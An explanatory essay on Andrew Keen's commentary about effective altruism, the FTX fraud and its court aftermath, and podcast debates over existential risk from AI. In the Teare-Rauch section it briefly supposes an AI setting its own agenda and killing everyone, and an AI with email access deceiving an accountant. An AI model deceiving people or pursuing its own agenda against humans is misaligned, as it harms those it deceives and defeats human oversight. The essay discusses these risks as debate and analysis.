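# Andrew Keen on effective altruism, longtermism and the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried

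## Who is Andrew Keen, and how were effective altruism and FTX connected?

Andrew Keen (born around 1960) is a British-American writer, broadcaster and former internet entrepreneur who has spent about twenty years criticising Silicon Valley. He has written four books about the internet and hosts Keen On America, a daily interview programme. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of the movement's most prominent donors until FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Keen and his guests have discussed Bankman-Fried's fall and, at times sceptically, the idea that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity, a danger Bankman-Fried's money helped pay people to work on. Keen's record makes it hard to check whether the scandal produced this scepticism.

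### Keen before FTX

Keen was born in London. He studied history at the University of London and political science at Berkeley, then taught at universities in Massachusetts. In 1995 he returned to Silicon Valley and founded Audiocafe.com, a start-up backed by Intel and SAP that folded in April 2000. He had therefore run a company during the first internet boom before he began writing against the second.

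That writing started in earnest with a 2006 essay in *The Weekly Standard* on Web 2.0, then the fashionable name for websites whose users supply the content. Keen called it a "grand utopian movement" and compared it to communist society as Marx imagined it. He was attacking the moral promise that the web would empower everyone's creativity, democratise the media and make amateurs the equals of experts. He expanded the essay into a book, *The Cult of the Amateur* (2007). Its main claim is that free and pirated material ruins the professionals who make reliable news, music and books, and that amateurs cannot replace them, since a blogger has no experienced editors and cannot send a team somewhere dangerous. Keen predicted that the professional music, newspaper and publishing businesses would last no more than twenty-five years if the habit continued.

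In *Digital Vertigo* (2012) he turned to social networks, arguing that constant visibility deprives people of privacy and solitude. He compared life on Facebook and Twitter to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Bentham also founded modern utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall, which strongly influenced effective altruism. Keen's comparison is about surveillance, though, and is not an early attack on effective altruists.

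Of Keen's four books, *The Internet Is Not the Answer* (2015) focuses the most on economics. Keen describes the internet as a vicious cycle that victimizes its own users, and argues that it has produced monopolists such as Apple and Amazon instead of the competition and fairness its champions promised. *How to Fix the Future* (2018) is milder. It compares the digital revolution to the industrial one, which societies eventually learned to manage, and recommends five tools: regulation, competitive innovation, social responsibility, education, and choice for workers and consumers.

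Keen distrusted Silicon Valley's moral promises long before 2022, but mostly the promise of liberation through technology, which differs from a promise to do good by careful calculation. *The Cult of the Amateur* defends trained expertise against enthusiasm, and a reader who knew only that book might have guessed that he would like a movement that tells donors to follow the evidence. In 2018 he included social responsibility among his remedies, so he had not given up on the conscience of the rich. His earlier work makes hostility to Bankman-Fried's circle unsurprising, but not certain.

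Some people in the industry never took the criticism seriously. Tim O'Reilly, the publisher who popularised the term Web 2.0, said in 2008 that Keen was just "looking for an angle" to sell a book. Keen does enjoy provoking people, but he wrote four books with the same broad worry over eleven years, which suggests that he means it.

His programme began in 2010 on the technology news site TechCrunch as Keen On. Now called Keen On America, it consists of daily interviews with writers and thinkers about American history, politics, technology, culture and business. By early 2026 it had run to nearly 2,800 episodes, an average of about one every two days. Keen also has a weekly discussion with the technology entrepreneur Keith Teare, based on Teare's newsletter *That Was the Week*. With so many episodes to fill, he will talk to people he disagrees with and about subjects he doesn't much care for.

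### The ideas behind effective altruism

Two groups started what became effective altruism. Carmichael (2023) recounts in *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* that in the United States, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left an investment firm in 2007 to found GiveWell, which looks for the charities that achieve the most per dollar. In Oxford, the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord and their colleagues ran one organisation that asked people to pledge part of their income and another that advised on careers. At the end of 2011 they put both under a single charity and, after some debate, named it the Centre for Effective Altruism.

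The careers advice included earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. Many people found this suggestion odd. The idea is old, and John Wesley told his followers to gain all they could, save all they could and give all they could, but the Oxford group added a calculation. If a banker's donations can pay the salaries of several charity workers, he may do more good than he would as a charity worker.

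Effective altruists often compare options with uncertain results by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a donor can fund either a health programme that is sure to save 100 lives or research with a 1% chance of saving 20,000 lives and a 99% chance of saving nobody. The health programme has an expected value of 100 lives, and the research has an expected value of 200 lives (0.01 × 20,000 + 0.99 × 0). A donor who goes by expected value alone will fund the research, knowing that it will almost certainly save nobody.

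The same reasoning leads some effective altruists to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live in it. MacAskill made the case to a general audience in *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022, three months before FTX failed. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. If we replace the 20,000 in the example with the whole future population, even a tiny reduction in such a risk can outweigh anything a charity does for people alive now. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six and considered AI the largest single source of that risk.

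Critics answer that nobody knows these probabilities to within a factor of ten, or perhaps a thousand, and that any error is multiplied by the same enormous population. Longtermists reply that people who ignore a risk are also assigning it a probability, roughly zero, with less thought. That dispute would exist without FTX. The scandal bears more directly on another gap in the method, which is that the formula doesn't account for whose money is at stake. Most effective altruists add a rule for this themselves. Years before the collapse, MacAskill and his colleague Benjamin Todd had advised readers not to take jobs that do serious harm for the sake of a greater good.

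### From a lunch at MIT to the Future Fund

MacAskill met Bankman-Fried in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology interested in utilitarian philosophy. According to a *New York Times* account quoted by Philosophy News, Bankman-Fried said over lunch that he wanted to work on animal welfare, and MacAskill suggested that he might do more good by working in a high-earning field and giving the money away. Michael Lewis, who wrote a book about Bankman-Fried, gives a similar account. In a passage quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *This Is Effective Altruism*, Lewis writes that the argument "struck Sam as simply right".

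The fullest version of the pitch comes from a profile published by Sequoia Capital, a venture firm that had invested in FTX and so had every reason to make its founder sound visionary. In the extract in *Sequoia Capital on how William MacAskill and Sam Bankman-Fried met* (2022), MacAskill reckons that saving a life costs $2,000, so a donor with a million dollars could save 500 people. By the same sum, a billionaire could save half a million and a trillionaire, in theory, half a billion. This would be true only if the price of saving a life stayed the same however much anyone spent, but the cheapest opportunities would run out long before a trillion dollars had been spent. Even so, it must have been an effective argument for a gifted student to aim for a very large fortune rather than a comfortable one.

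According to Tiku (2022), in *The do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny*, the effective altruism movement had spent more than a decade encouraging bright students at elite universities to take lucrative jobs in finance. Bankman-Fried went to the trading firm Jane Street, then started a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research, and in 2019 founded FTX, an exchange where customers could buy, sell and store cryptocurrency. *Forbes* ranked him the 41st-richest American at his peak.

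The FTX Future Fund, launched in February 2022, was the main channel from that fortune to longtermist projects. It set out to give away at least $100 million in its first year and had committed about $160 million by September. Among the largest items on its public list of grants were these:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $15 million | Further grants on longtermist issues, including nuclear weapons policy |
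| Centre for Effective Altruism | about $14 million | Conferences, student groups and online resources |
| Our World in Data | $7.5 million | Expanding its website of global statistics |
| Ought | $5 million | An AI research assistant |

The fund made AI risk a high priority. In September 2022 it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its staff's estimates of when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. MacAskill, an adviser to the fund, resigned together with its staff on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised.

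The movement and FTX were thus connected through Bankman-Fried's career, a good deal of money and some personal friendships. These ties do not show that Bankman-Fried believed in effective altruism, let alone that it caused the fraud. When the podcast host Spencer Greenberg interviewed MacAskill in April 2024 for Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), one question was still whether Bankman-Fried had ever really held the movement's principles.

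### The collapse and the courts

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda held a large amount of FTT, a token that FTX had issued. Alameda's finances therefore depended heavily on confidence in its sister company. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay because about $8 billion of it was missing.

Bankman-Fried had told customers that their deposits were safe while he moved billions of dollars to Alameda and spent the money on property, political contributions and investments. A New York jury found him guilty in November 2023 on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. Kaplan counted $8 billion in losses to customers, $1.7 billion to investors and $1.3 billion to lenders (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's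 fraud conviction*).

Bankman-Fried has argued ever since that the money was recoverable. The claim has some merit, because FTX had bought a stake in the AI company Anthropic. The technology writer Molly White notes that the stake became very valuable after the collapse and substantially helped to repay customers. On appeal he argued that Kaplan should have let him show the jury that his investments were sound, but the Second Circuit Court of Appeals rejected this on 12 June 2026. The judges held that a person commits fraud by obtaining money through a material lie, whether or not he means the victim to end up poorer. On this reading, a gamble's good expected value is no defence if the gambler lied to get the money. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) quotes the opinion as saying that the transfers to Alameda defrauded customers "regardless of how strongly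 he believed he might later return the money".

The same court upheld the forfeiture, ruling that it was not an excessive fine under the Eighth Amendment, according to the summary in the American Bankruptcy Institute's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*. Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026) reports that Kaplan had already rejected a separate request for a new trial in April, which Bankman-Fried wrote himself and then tried to withdraw.

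Bankman-Fried was seeking relief in two ways in the autumn of 2026. In September he asked the Supreme Court to hear his case, again challenging the handling of evidence about his investments and the size of the forfeiture. In the CNN report excerpted in Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction* (2026), his lawyer contends that the victims did not actually lose money. News outlets had reported no decision on the petition by early December.

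Bankman-Fried had also applied to President Trump for a pardon by 8 June, the date of AFP's *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon* (2026). Oddly, he asked for a "pardon after completion of sentence". Delouya explains in *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Trump for a pardon* that this would leave the conviction standing and restore rights such as voting and jury service once he had served his term. Even that looks unlikely, since Bitcoin Magazine reports that Trump has said publicly he will not grant it.

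### Where Keen's views can be found

Keen published the last of his four books in 2018, and Bankman-Fried founded FTX in 2019, so the books contain nothing about the scandal. They are still the most carefully considered evidence of how Keen thinks. He has no known essay on effective altruism.

Keen's remarks on his programme are better evidence on that subject, but his questions may not reflect his own views. According to the programme's publicity, he "cross-examines" his guests and asks impertinent questions, and an interviewer of that sort will put a hostile case to a guest because it makes for a good answer. A flat statement in Keen's own voice is therefore much stronger evidence than a barbed question, and a remark he repeats to different guests is stronger still.

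The episode titles and descriptions, which advertise the interviews, are reliable about who came on and what the conversation covered, but they are poor evidence of who believes what. A 2025 description on Keen On America, for an interview with the strategist Jason Pack, opens with advice to Americans that "it's time to move to Europe!" Pack had moved to London, so the line is presumably a playful version of his opinion, but it is neither quoted nor attributed to him, and Keen may or may not agree with it. Other descriptions attribute some claims but not others. One on Keen On America attributes to a guest called Bale the view that cuts at *The Washington Post* were "utterly reprehensible", then reports the journalist Michael Wolff's efforts to interest the press in another story without attributing that to anyone.

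Even if Keen wrote a description himself, he would often be paraphrasing somebody else. Most of the available material on his Bankman-Fried and AI-risk episodes consists of such descriptions or of arguments his guests made.

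## How did Keen and his guests explain Bankman-Fried's fall?

Keen's guests mostly treated the fall of FTX as a familiar kind of financial scandal. They talked about the people who had looked the other way, Bankman-Fried's character and home town, and weak regulation. Effective altruism does not appear in the titles or descriptions of these episodes. Over the same period, other writers argued that the movement's ideas were to blame, and its defenders responded.

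### Doubts about crypto came first

Keen was interviewing critics of cryptocurrency before the public knew of any trouble at FTX. One interview, with the author Colin Read, was titled *Not the People's Money: Uncovering Bitcoin's Catastrophic Economic and Environmental Costs*. Lit Hub, a literary website that used to publish Keen's interviews, dates it to 1 November 2022, the day before CoinDesk's report started the run on the exchange.

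Two more interviews probably date from the slump in crypto prices earlier that year, though Lit Hub gives no date for either. In *The Crypto-Crash and Why the Party Might Finally Be Over*, Keen talks to Gian Volpicelli, an editor at *WIRED UK*. His guest in *Is Today's Crypto Crash Terminal or Just Another Chapter* is Ethan Lou, a former Reuters reporter who first bought Bitcoin in 2013. The full title of the second interview raises the possibility that crypto is bound to take over the financial system anyway, so the programme's publicity was not uniformly hostile to it.

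Doubts about crypto came before the scandal but were not predictions of it, because Bitcoin could waste electricity and ruin small investors even if every exchange kept its customers' deposits safe.

### Enablers and a "monstrous" man

Keen interviewed Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School on 2 December 2022, three weeks after the bankruptcy. Lit Hub's *Crypto, #MeToo, Theranos, and January 6* presents him as the author of *Complicit*, a book about how people enable wrongdoing. Harvard Magazine (2023) summarises his argument that blaming a single villain hides the dozens or even hundreds of assistants, consultants, investors and relatives who made the villain's conduct possible. The title of Keen's episode mentions crypto but not FTX, though New Books Network applies the argument to FTX when introducing a different interview with Bazerman. In that account, the enablers include people who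 "trade on privilege, defer to authority, or have their trust exploited".

This is a good explanation of how a fraud lasts once others tolerate it, but it explains much less about why someone commits the fraud in the first place.

Keith Teare's review of the year, Lit Hub's *A Crypto Winter and the Dawn of the AI Age*, emphasizes the market. A crypto winter is a long slump in prices. Slumps expose frauds because customers ask for their money back and lenders call in their loans. The slump may therefore explain why FTX failed when it did, but it can't explain why the money was missing.

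The bluntest explanation came on 4 January 2023, in an interview that Lit Hub headed *The Ponzi Boys*. The subtitle was a question about what makes Bankman-Fried and the financier Bernie Madoff the same "monstrous" type of person, which presupposes that they are alike. The guest, the radio host Jim Campbell, had written a book about Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Keen On America's description of the episode is almost entirely about Campbell's career and does not show whether "monstrous" was his word, Keen's or a headline writer's.

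The comparison with Madoff makes it harder to blame effective altruism. Madoff had no theory about maximising the good of humanity, so if he and Bankman-Fried were the same type, someone can be that type without such a theory. But the likeness is far from exact, because Madoff invented his investment returns, while FTX was a working exchange whose founder took the deposits.

### Palo Alto

Bankman-Fried's parents came up in a 2023 interview with Malcolm Harris, who had written a history of Palo Alto, the Californian town beside Stanford University. Lit Hub's *Malcolm Harris on the Larger Than Life Characters of Silicon Valley* lists them among topics that include the railway magnate Leland Stanford, eugenics and the black sweaters of Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company Theranos was also a fraud. This grouping suggests a local culture that produces such people, but the description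 doesn't give Harris's conclusions. After the guilty verdict in November 2023, Keen On America billed Teare as talking about "Sam Bankman-Fried and Palo Alto".

Growing up around Stanford is a weak explanation for Bankman-Fried's crime, since plenty of professors' children grow up there and don't steal. His family is more interesting. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen describes both parents as well-known Stanford law professors and the mother as a famous consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results. Bankman-Fried agrees that he was arguing with her about moral philosophy at fourteen. He met MacAskill years later, so even if consequentialism did contribute to the fraud, he did not first learn it from effective altruism.

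The German artist Hito Steyerl gave a stranger account shortly before the verdict. The full title of Keen On's *Why our cyborg AI future may already have arrived* places that future in the "trained-on-jargon 'person'" of Bankman-Fried. The joke is presumably that he had learned a vocabulary and could repeat it fluently, as a chatbot does, without meaning much by it. It is unclear from the description whether the jargon was that of crypto, philanthropy or both.

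### Frank Vogl and the "semi-legal" FTX

Keen's own words are easiest to find in his conversations with Frank Vogl, a co-founder of the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International. In early 2024, in episode 1930 of Keen On America, they discussed the "marketing scammers" behind crypto's growing respectability. Vogl returned after the presidential election that November for *Frank Vogl on whether Donald Trump 2.0 will be a semi-legal repeat*. Keen probably wrote the episode's description, since it refers to "my" friend Frank. It suggests that Trump's second administration might resemble a semi-legal FTX and be remembered as the "Bitcoin Presidency".

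Vogl returned to Keen On America on 16 February 2025. Keen recalled that they had discussed whether Trump's return would be "a semi-legal repeat of the Sam Bankman-Fried FTX debacle", and asked whether things were as bad as they had feared. Vogl thought things might get worse than in 2008. He said banks were lobbying to hold less money in reserve, which would leave them freer to speculate, and their executives' bonuses depended on short-term profits. Technology companies such as Elon Musk's X might also start taking deposits and making loans without supervision. He expected crypto to remain a minor part of the wider economy, but worried that criminals would launder money through it and that the Trump family would profit from deregulating it.

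FTX fits the second of Vogl's worries rather well, since it held the public's money much as a bank does, without a bank's supervision.

Keen repeatedly challenged Vogl. "Capitalism is about dancing, Frank. It's about taking risk, isn't it?" he said, borrowing a phrase from Vogl, and he later told Vogl he was sounding "a bit reactionary, maybe alarmist". These were an interviewer's provocations, and Keen's direct statements were closer to Vogl's view. He called Melania Trump's cryptocurrency "an enormous speculative bubble, like the tulip speculation", described investing in crypto as "entirely speculative", and ended by saying that he hoped Vogl was wrong but suspected he might be right. Neither man mentioned effective altruism.

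One objection to blaming weak regulation is that Bankman-Fried's conduct was already illegal, but supervision would still have helped by catching him sooner. He understood this. Ten months before the collapse, he told Cowen that a good rule for stablecoins, tokens designed to hold the value of a dollar, would require full backing and audits to confirm that the money was in the bank, but nobody imposed an equivalent rule on FTX.

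Only one known description of a Keen On episode names effective altruism, and it does not concern FTX. The guest, in October 2025, was Jim Fruchterman, founder of the technology non-profit Tech Matters. According to the summary in Keen's *The AI Pioneer Who Chose Purpose Over Profit*, Fruchterman thinks the movement has gone "out of control" because some donors care so much about measurable results that they dismiss spending on education or women's rights as "immoral" compared with deworming programmes. Critics of Bankman-Fried's philanthropy usually make nearly the opposite complaint, since much of his giving went to longtermist projects whose results nobody could measure. Fruchterman's opinion is also not evidence of Keen's.

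### Blaming the ideas

Critics of effective altruism have been much readier than Keen's guests to find fault with the philosophy. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary argues that effective altruists compare single interventions by the wellbeing they produce, and so neglect the institutions that keep people poor. This approach suits rich donors, who can take their success as a sign that they should save the world instead of asking how they got their money. Longtermism then raises the stakes so far that preventing extinction "would justify almost any means". Crary grants that not all longtermists contemplate extreme measures, but she finds few safeguards against them in longtermist reasoning.

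Crary calls the suspicions against Bankman-Fried "a sideshow to the main event" and holds that longtermism is corrupt even when its followers obey every law. She doesn't offer her critique as an explanation of the fraud. Her argument would be just as strong if FTX had been solvent, so the scandal does little to support it.

Leif Wenar, also a philosopher, calls effective altruism the philosophy of Bankman-Fried in *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* (2024), whose subtitle proposes to put that "ruinous philosophy on trial". In a passage quoted on the website Werd.io, he follows the logic of earning to give. Someone who is earning to give should maximise his wealth, and if he thinks he must squeeze a profit out of every moment, he will never spend money on "boring grown-up things like auditors and a chief financial officer". Eventually, what is good for him now and what is good for everyone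 for ever start to look the same.

The last step is psychologically believable. The step about auditors is weaker, because auditors protect a fortune, and a donor who wanted to give away as much as possible over forty years should have hired good ones. Bankman-Fried neglected them, so he was maximising badly. Wenar can answer that people who try to maximise often do it badly, and that a philosophy should be judged partly by what its followers are likely to do with it. But what they do with it depends heavily on their character. The journalist David Morris, in *“Earn to Give” and the Ethics of Mediocrity*, writes that earning to give suited Bankman-Fried's mixture of "vast ambition, and a near-total lack of direction", which makes his character at least half of the explanation.

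### A bet that ends in ruin

The best evidence for blaming the ideas comes from Bankman-Fried himself. In the interview with Cowen, recorded in January 2022, he agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian in Bentham's tradition. Cowen asked whether such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare, caring only about a gamble's expected value and not about how widely the results might vary. Bankman-Fried answered, "Yes, that I feel very strongly about."

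Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried wanted to be sure that the second Earth would add its full value, and he wondered how anyone could know the odds were real. With those caveats, he accepted the hypothetical. When Cowen said Bankman-Fried would keep playing until nothing was left, Bankman-Fried replied that he might instead end up with "an enormously valuable existence".

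If the player starts with 1 unit and stakes everything each time, his expected holding after one round is 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02, a gain of 2%. To have anything after *n* rounds, he must win all of them. The probability of that is 0.51ⁿ, and he then holds 2ⁿ units.

| Rounds | Chance of having anything left | Holding if he has won every round | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
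| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

After ten rounds the expected value is up by 22%, but only because about one player in 840 has become very rich. The rest have lost everything. A risk-neutral player never has a reason to stop, because the next round always has a positive expected value, so he is practically certain to be ruined eventually. For a gambler who wants his money to grow steadily, the Kelly criterion, a standard betting formula, recommends staking only about 2% of it each round at these odds.

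Most people are cautious with money because a second million dollars is worth less to them than the first. A utilitarian counting lives doesn't have this reason for caution, since the thousandth life matters as much as the first. That gives the utilitarian a serious argument for taking large risks, which is very dangerous when the person acting on it runs a financial company.

But the game Bankman-Fried discussed with Cowen explains recklessness, not fraud. A man can lose his own fortune on such bets without being dishonest. FTX's customers had not agreed to the bets, and Bankman-Fried told them their deposits were safe. To explain the fraud, we would also have to assume he thought lying to people was acceptable when the expected value was good enough, and nothing he said to Cowen about the game implies that.

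Simple self-interest could also lead to the same behaviour, without any philosophy. Suppose a man gambles $100 of other people's money on a 40% chance of doubling it, keeps any winnings and leaves the owners with any loss. His expected gain is $40 and the owners' expected loss is $60, so he has a reason to take the bet even though it is a bad one overall. Keen made much the same point about banks in his conversation with Vogl: "that's great if they win, but if they lose, we all lose".

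### The replies

Effective altruists quickly disowned Bankman-Fried. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that MacAskill co-founded, had presented him in a podcast as a positive example of an ambitious career. Six days after the bankruptcy, it added a note: "To say the least, we no longer endorse that."

Deciding whether to disown any of the ideas was harder. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work on poverty inspired the movement, had already expressed doubts about longtermism in October 2021, a year before FTX collapsed. Crary reports his argument that helping people escape poverty and get an education is about as likely as anything to improve the long-term future, and will have been worth doing even if it doesn't. His position shows that a person can keep effective altruism and drop the emphasis on extinction. Crary thinks this would not be enough, because she considers the original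 movement just as blind to injustice.

In a 2024 essay, the political scientist Yascha Mounk writes that it is "far too simple" to reject effective altruism because Bankman-Fried is a fraud, but that the case illustrates some real defects. One is that earning to give relies on a 22-year-old's ideals surviving decades among rich people. Mounk believes that Bankman-Fried was sincere when he joined Jane Street, and that a few years of phenomenal wealth were enough to change him. Another defect is what Mounk calls providentialism, in which people who believe they have a vital part in a world-historical cause find it easy to excuse themselves from ordinary rules.

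These two diagnoses imply different motives. If wealth corrupted Bankman-Fried, he took the money because he cared less about doing good than he once had, whereas if providentialism did, he took it because he still cared and thought his cause entitled him to it. The ideas helped to justify the crime only in the second case, and Mounk's evidence for that is an imagined inner monologue. The lavish spending fits the first case better, though a person can deceive himself in both ways at once.

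MacAskill answered Mounk in person in November 2025, in Mounk's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*. He says he feels "great shame" at having introduced Bankman-Fried to the movement, and blames "the corruption of power and success" together with Bankman-Fried's arrogance and appetite for risk. He also addresses the wider worry that people's values drift. He guesses that people who earn to give are less likely to abandon their altruism than badly paid charity workers, because people earning to give like their jobs and can live comfortably on half their income. He may be right about the average, but one corrupted billionaire can do more harm than a thousand bankers who keep giving can undo.

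According to a summary posted under AnonymousTurtle's *Sam Harris and William MacAskill on SBF & EA* (2024), neither MacAskill nor the podcaster Sam Harris thinks less of effective altruism's principles because of FTX. Harris compared rejecting effective altruism over Bankman-Fried to rejecting vegetarianism over Hitler's diet. The analogy assumes that effective altruism had as little to do with Bankman-Fried's crimes as vegetarianism had to do with Hitler's, but Wenar thinks that earning to give led to Bankman-Fried's crimes.

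MacAskill argues, more usefully, that we should never rely on a powerful person's good character, and that crypto lacked the oversight and checks and balances that would have made this unnecessary. He has an interest in saying so, because it shifts blame away from his philosophy. But Vogl told Keen something similar, and the argument still leaves the movement's leaders open to blame. Crary cites a *Semafor* report that effective altruists were debating Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018, four years before they lost his funding, which is what we would expect from Bazerman's theory of enablers.

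## Did the FTX collapse shape how Keen treats existential risk from AI?

Some of Bankman-Fried's money went to people who feared that AI could wipe out humanity. Keen has discussed that fear on his programme many times since FTX failed, and has himself said far more about it than about Bankman-Fried's philanthropy. He finds much talk of extinction overheated, but he won't agree that AI is safe. In the known descriptions of these episodes, he never gives FTX or effective altruism as a reason for either opinion.

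### Adam Becker and Kristian Rönn

The science journalist Adam Becker appeared on Keen On America in 2025 to discuss *More Everything Forever*, his attack on the ambitions of technology billionaires. According to the show's summary, he calls fears of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, unfounded, partly because they treat intelligence as a single, measurable trait. The argument he rejects is roughly that a machine slightly cleverer than its designers could design a cleverer one, and so on, until machines outclass people at everything. But if intelligence is a bundle of separate skills, a machine that gets better at writing software may get no better at running a war.

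This is a fair objection to the simplest version of the argument, but a machine wouldn't have to beat us at everything to be dangerous. Skill at hacking, persuasion and AI research might be enough, and developers can train one system in all three. Becker's other complaint, that AI systems are "solutions in search of a problem", has held up poorly. About a year later, in Keen On America's *Anthropic Trounces OpenAI with Its Papal Pivot*, Keith Teare reported that Anthropic's Claude had rebuilt a workflow at his firm in an hour, a job that would have taken days by hand. Teare doesn't admire Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so he had little reason to flatter the product.

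Becker would rather people worried about AI's energy use, its misuse and climate change. He also sees eugenicist ideas in the way Silicon Valley talks about intelligence. He has not softened since, and Karpf, in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, praises the "scathing" review Becker later wrote of a book predicting extinction by AI.

Kristian Rönn takes existential risk from AI seriously. He worked on global catastrophic risks at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre where much longtermist thinking developed, before co-founding a company that makes sustainability-accounting software. The title of his Keen On interview, *why, in the short term, we all might be dead*, plays on Keynes's joke about the long run. Rönn thinks we evolved to take benefits now and ignore later costs, and that countries face the same pressure. A government that pauses to make a weapon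 safe may lose to one that doesn't, so all of them race, even if each would prefer that nobody did. He fears AI mainly because it could make other weapons more destructive and help people engineer pandemics.

Rönn's remedy, as Keen On America summarises it, is to control critical parts of the supply chain, such as AI chips, much as nuclear treaties restrict the materials for a bomb. Advanced chips are easier to control than software, which anyone can copy, because very few companies can make them. But governments would have to cooperate, and Rönn's own theory implies that they are bad at it, though he is hopeful that better incentives can change that. His argument doesn't depend on concern for trillions of future people, since an engineered pandemic would be bad enough for those alive now.

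Other critics of the industry have appeared on Keen On America without taking either side. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, interviewed about his book *Taming Silicon Valley*, complained that billionaires such as OpenAI's Sam Altman were building an AI future for themselves, an objection that doesn't require any view about extinction.

### Keith Teare against Jonathan Rauch

Teare is the most frequent of these guests and the most confident. "AI is not dangerous," he said in April 2026, in Keen On's *Let's Just Say It Out Loud*. A month later Jonathan Rauch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, came on the show to find out why he believed that. Keen introduced Teare in *Can Keith Teare Convince Jonathan Rauch That AI Is Benign?* as "just about the only person in the universe" who does. Rauch raised lost jobs, political upheaval, damage to mental health and malicious users, and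 finally the possibility of an AI setting its own agenda and killing everyone.

Teare answered the last worry by describing how a language model works. It learns how words go together from an enormous amount of text, then produces an answer one word at a time. He saw no awareness or plan in this, and thought such a system was no cleverer than a calculator. Rauch replied that a mind emerges from a brain made of dumb neurons. According to the fuller notes on Keen On America, Teare then fell back on a different argument, that people decide what an AI can do. "The dangers are human," he said. An AI can send email only if people give it access to email.

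Rauch is more convincing in the first exchange, because we can infer very little about what the whole can do from the simplicity of its parts. Teare's point about permissions is stronger, but people often grant permissions without foreseeing how a system will use them. A program with access to email can arrange a meeting or deceive an accountant. Companies also have a commercial reason to grant as many permissions as possible, since an assistant that can do more is worth more. So the dangers could be human, in Teare's sense, and still include extinction.

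By the end, Rauch thought his worst fear was unlikely to come true unless humans made it happen. But he also doubted that humans would handle the technology maturely, so he conceded less than it seems.

Teare also told Rauch that whenever a big technological change is ambiguous, somebody makes money from doubt, and he gave nuclear power and climate change as earlier examples. Climate change is an awkward example for him because the planet is warming even though people make money from the issue. He accepts that the fears wouldn't sell if they were unreasonable.

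In April he applied the theory to Amodei, whose warnings he read as a pitch for government backing without government control. In June, Keen reported in *Payback's a Bitch, Baby!* that the US Commerce Department had told OpenAI and Anthropic they needed approval for who could buy their most advanced models. Teare said the two companies had brought this on themselves by "crying wolf" to hold back competitors. Teare may be right, but a company can gain from a warning that is also true, so the theory gives us a reason to check what Amodei says, not to assume it is false.

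### Keen's replies

Keen has repeatedly declined to agree with Teare. He answered the April declaration with "I'm certainly not so sure" and mocked its certainty by telling listeners to repeat it as if they were in a "Silicon Valley seminary".

Keen liked Teare's utopia even less. In Keen On America's *That Sounds Incredibly Boring* (10 May 2026), Teare imagines a society with plenty for everyone, where nobody has to work and government almost disappears. Keen told him, "I don't want to live in that kind of society." The description, which Keen wrote in the first person, also contains his harshest known words about fear of AI. He complains of "ridiculous hysteria about AI" and finds the promise of abundance as "somnolent" as the fear that AI will wipe out civilisation.

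His reason was that history is mostly unintended, as the podcaster Patrick Wyman had told him a few days earlier. Keen concluded that AI is "just one chapter" in it. They also discussed Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrongly predicted that population growth would exhaust the Earth's resources within a generation. Keen's lesson was that both the doomers and the optimists are probably wrong about AI.

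Ehrlich's failure is a good reason to distrust confident prophets, but we can't infer from it how large any particular danger is. If history is as unpredictable as Wyman thinks, nobody can be confident that we will survive AI either. Calling AI one chapter also assumes that there will be another, which is what's in dispute.

By September, Keen sounded different. Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had just called for a slowdown in AI, and Keen wrote in the description of Keen On America's *Shut Up or Shut Down?* (2026) that the mood had "finally shifted". Teare thought a slowdown made no sense. He argued that once AI can improve itself, people either control it or they don't, so governments should leave it alone or switch it off. Keen agreed only in part. "I don't disagree," he wrote. "The real world, however, is forever half-pregnant." Keen thought so much of the American economy depended on investment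 in AI that nobody would shut it down without a disaster on the scale of 9/11 or COVID.

Teare called the chain of events by which AI might threaten humanity "fantastical", since it would need biological or nuclear weapons. Keen replied that flying hijacked planes into the World Trade Center had been fantastical too. Teare said that 9/11 was "one airplane". It was four, but he presumably meant that no such attack comes close to ending humanity, which is true. Keen's comparison shows how badly people can fail to imagine a disaster, but it can't show that AI will cause one.

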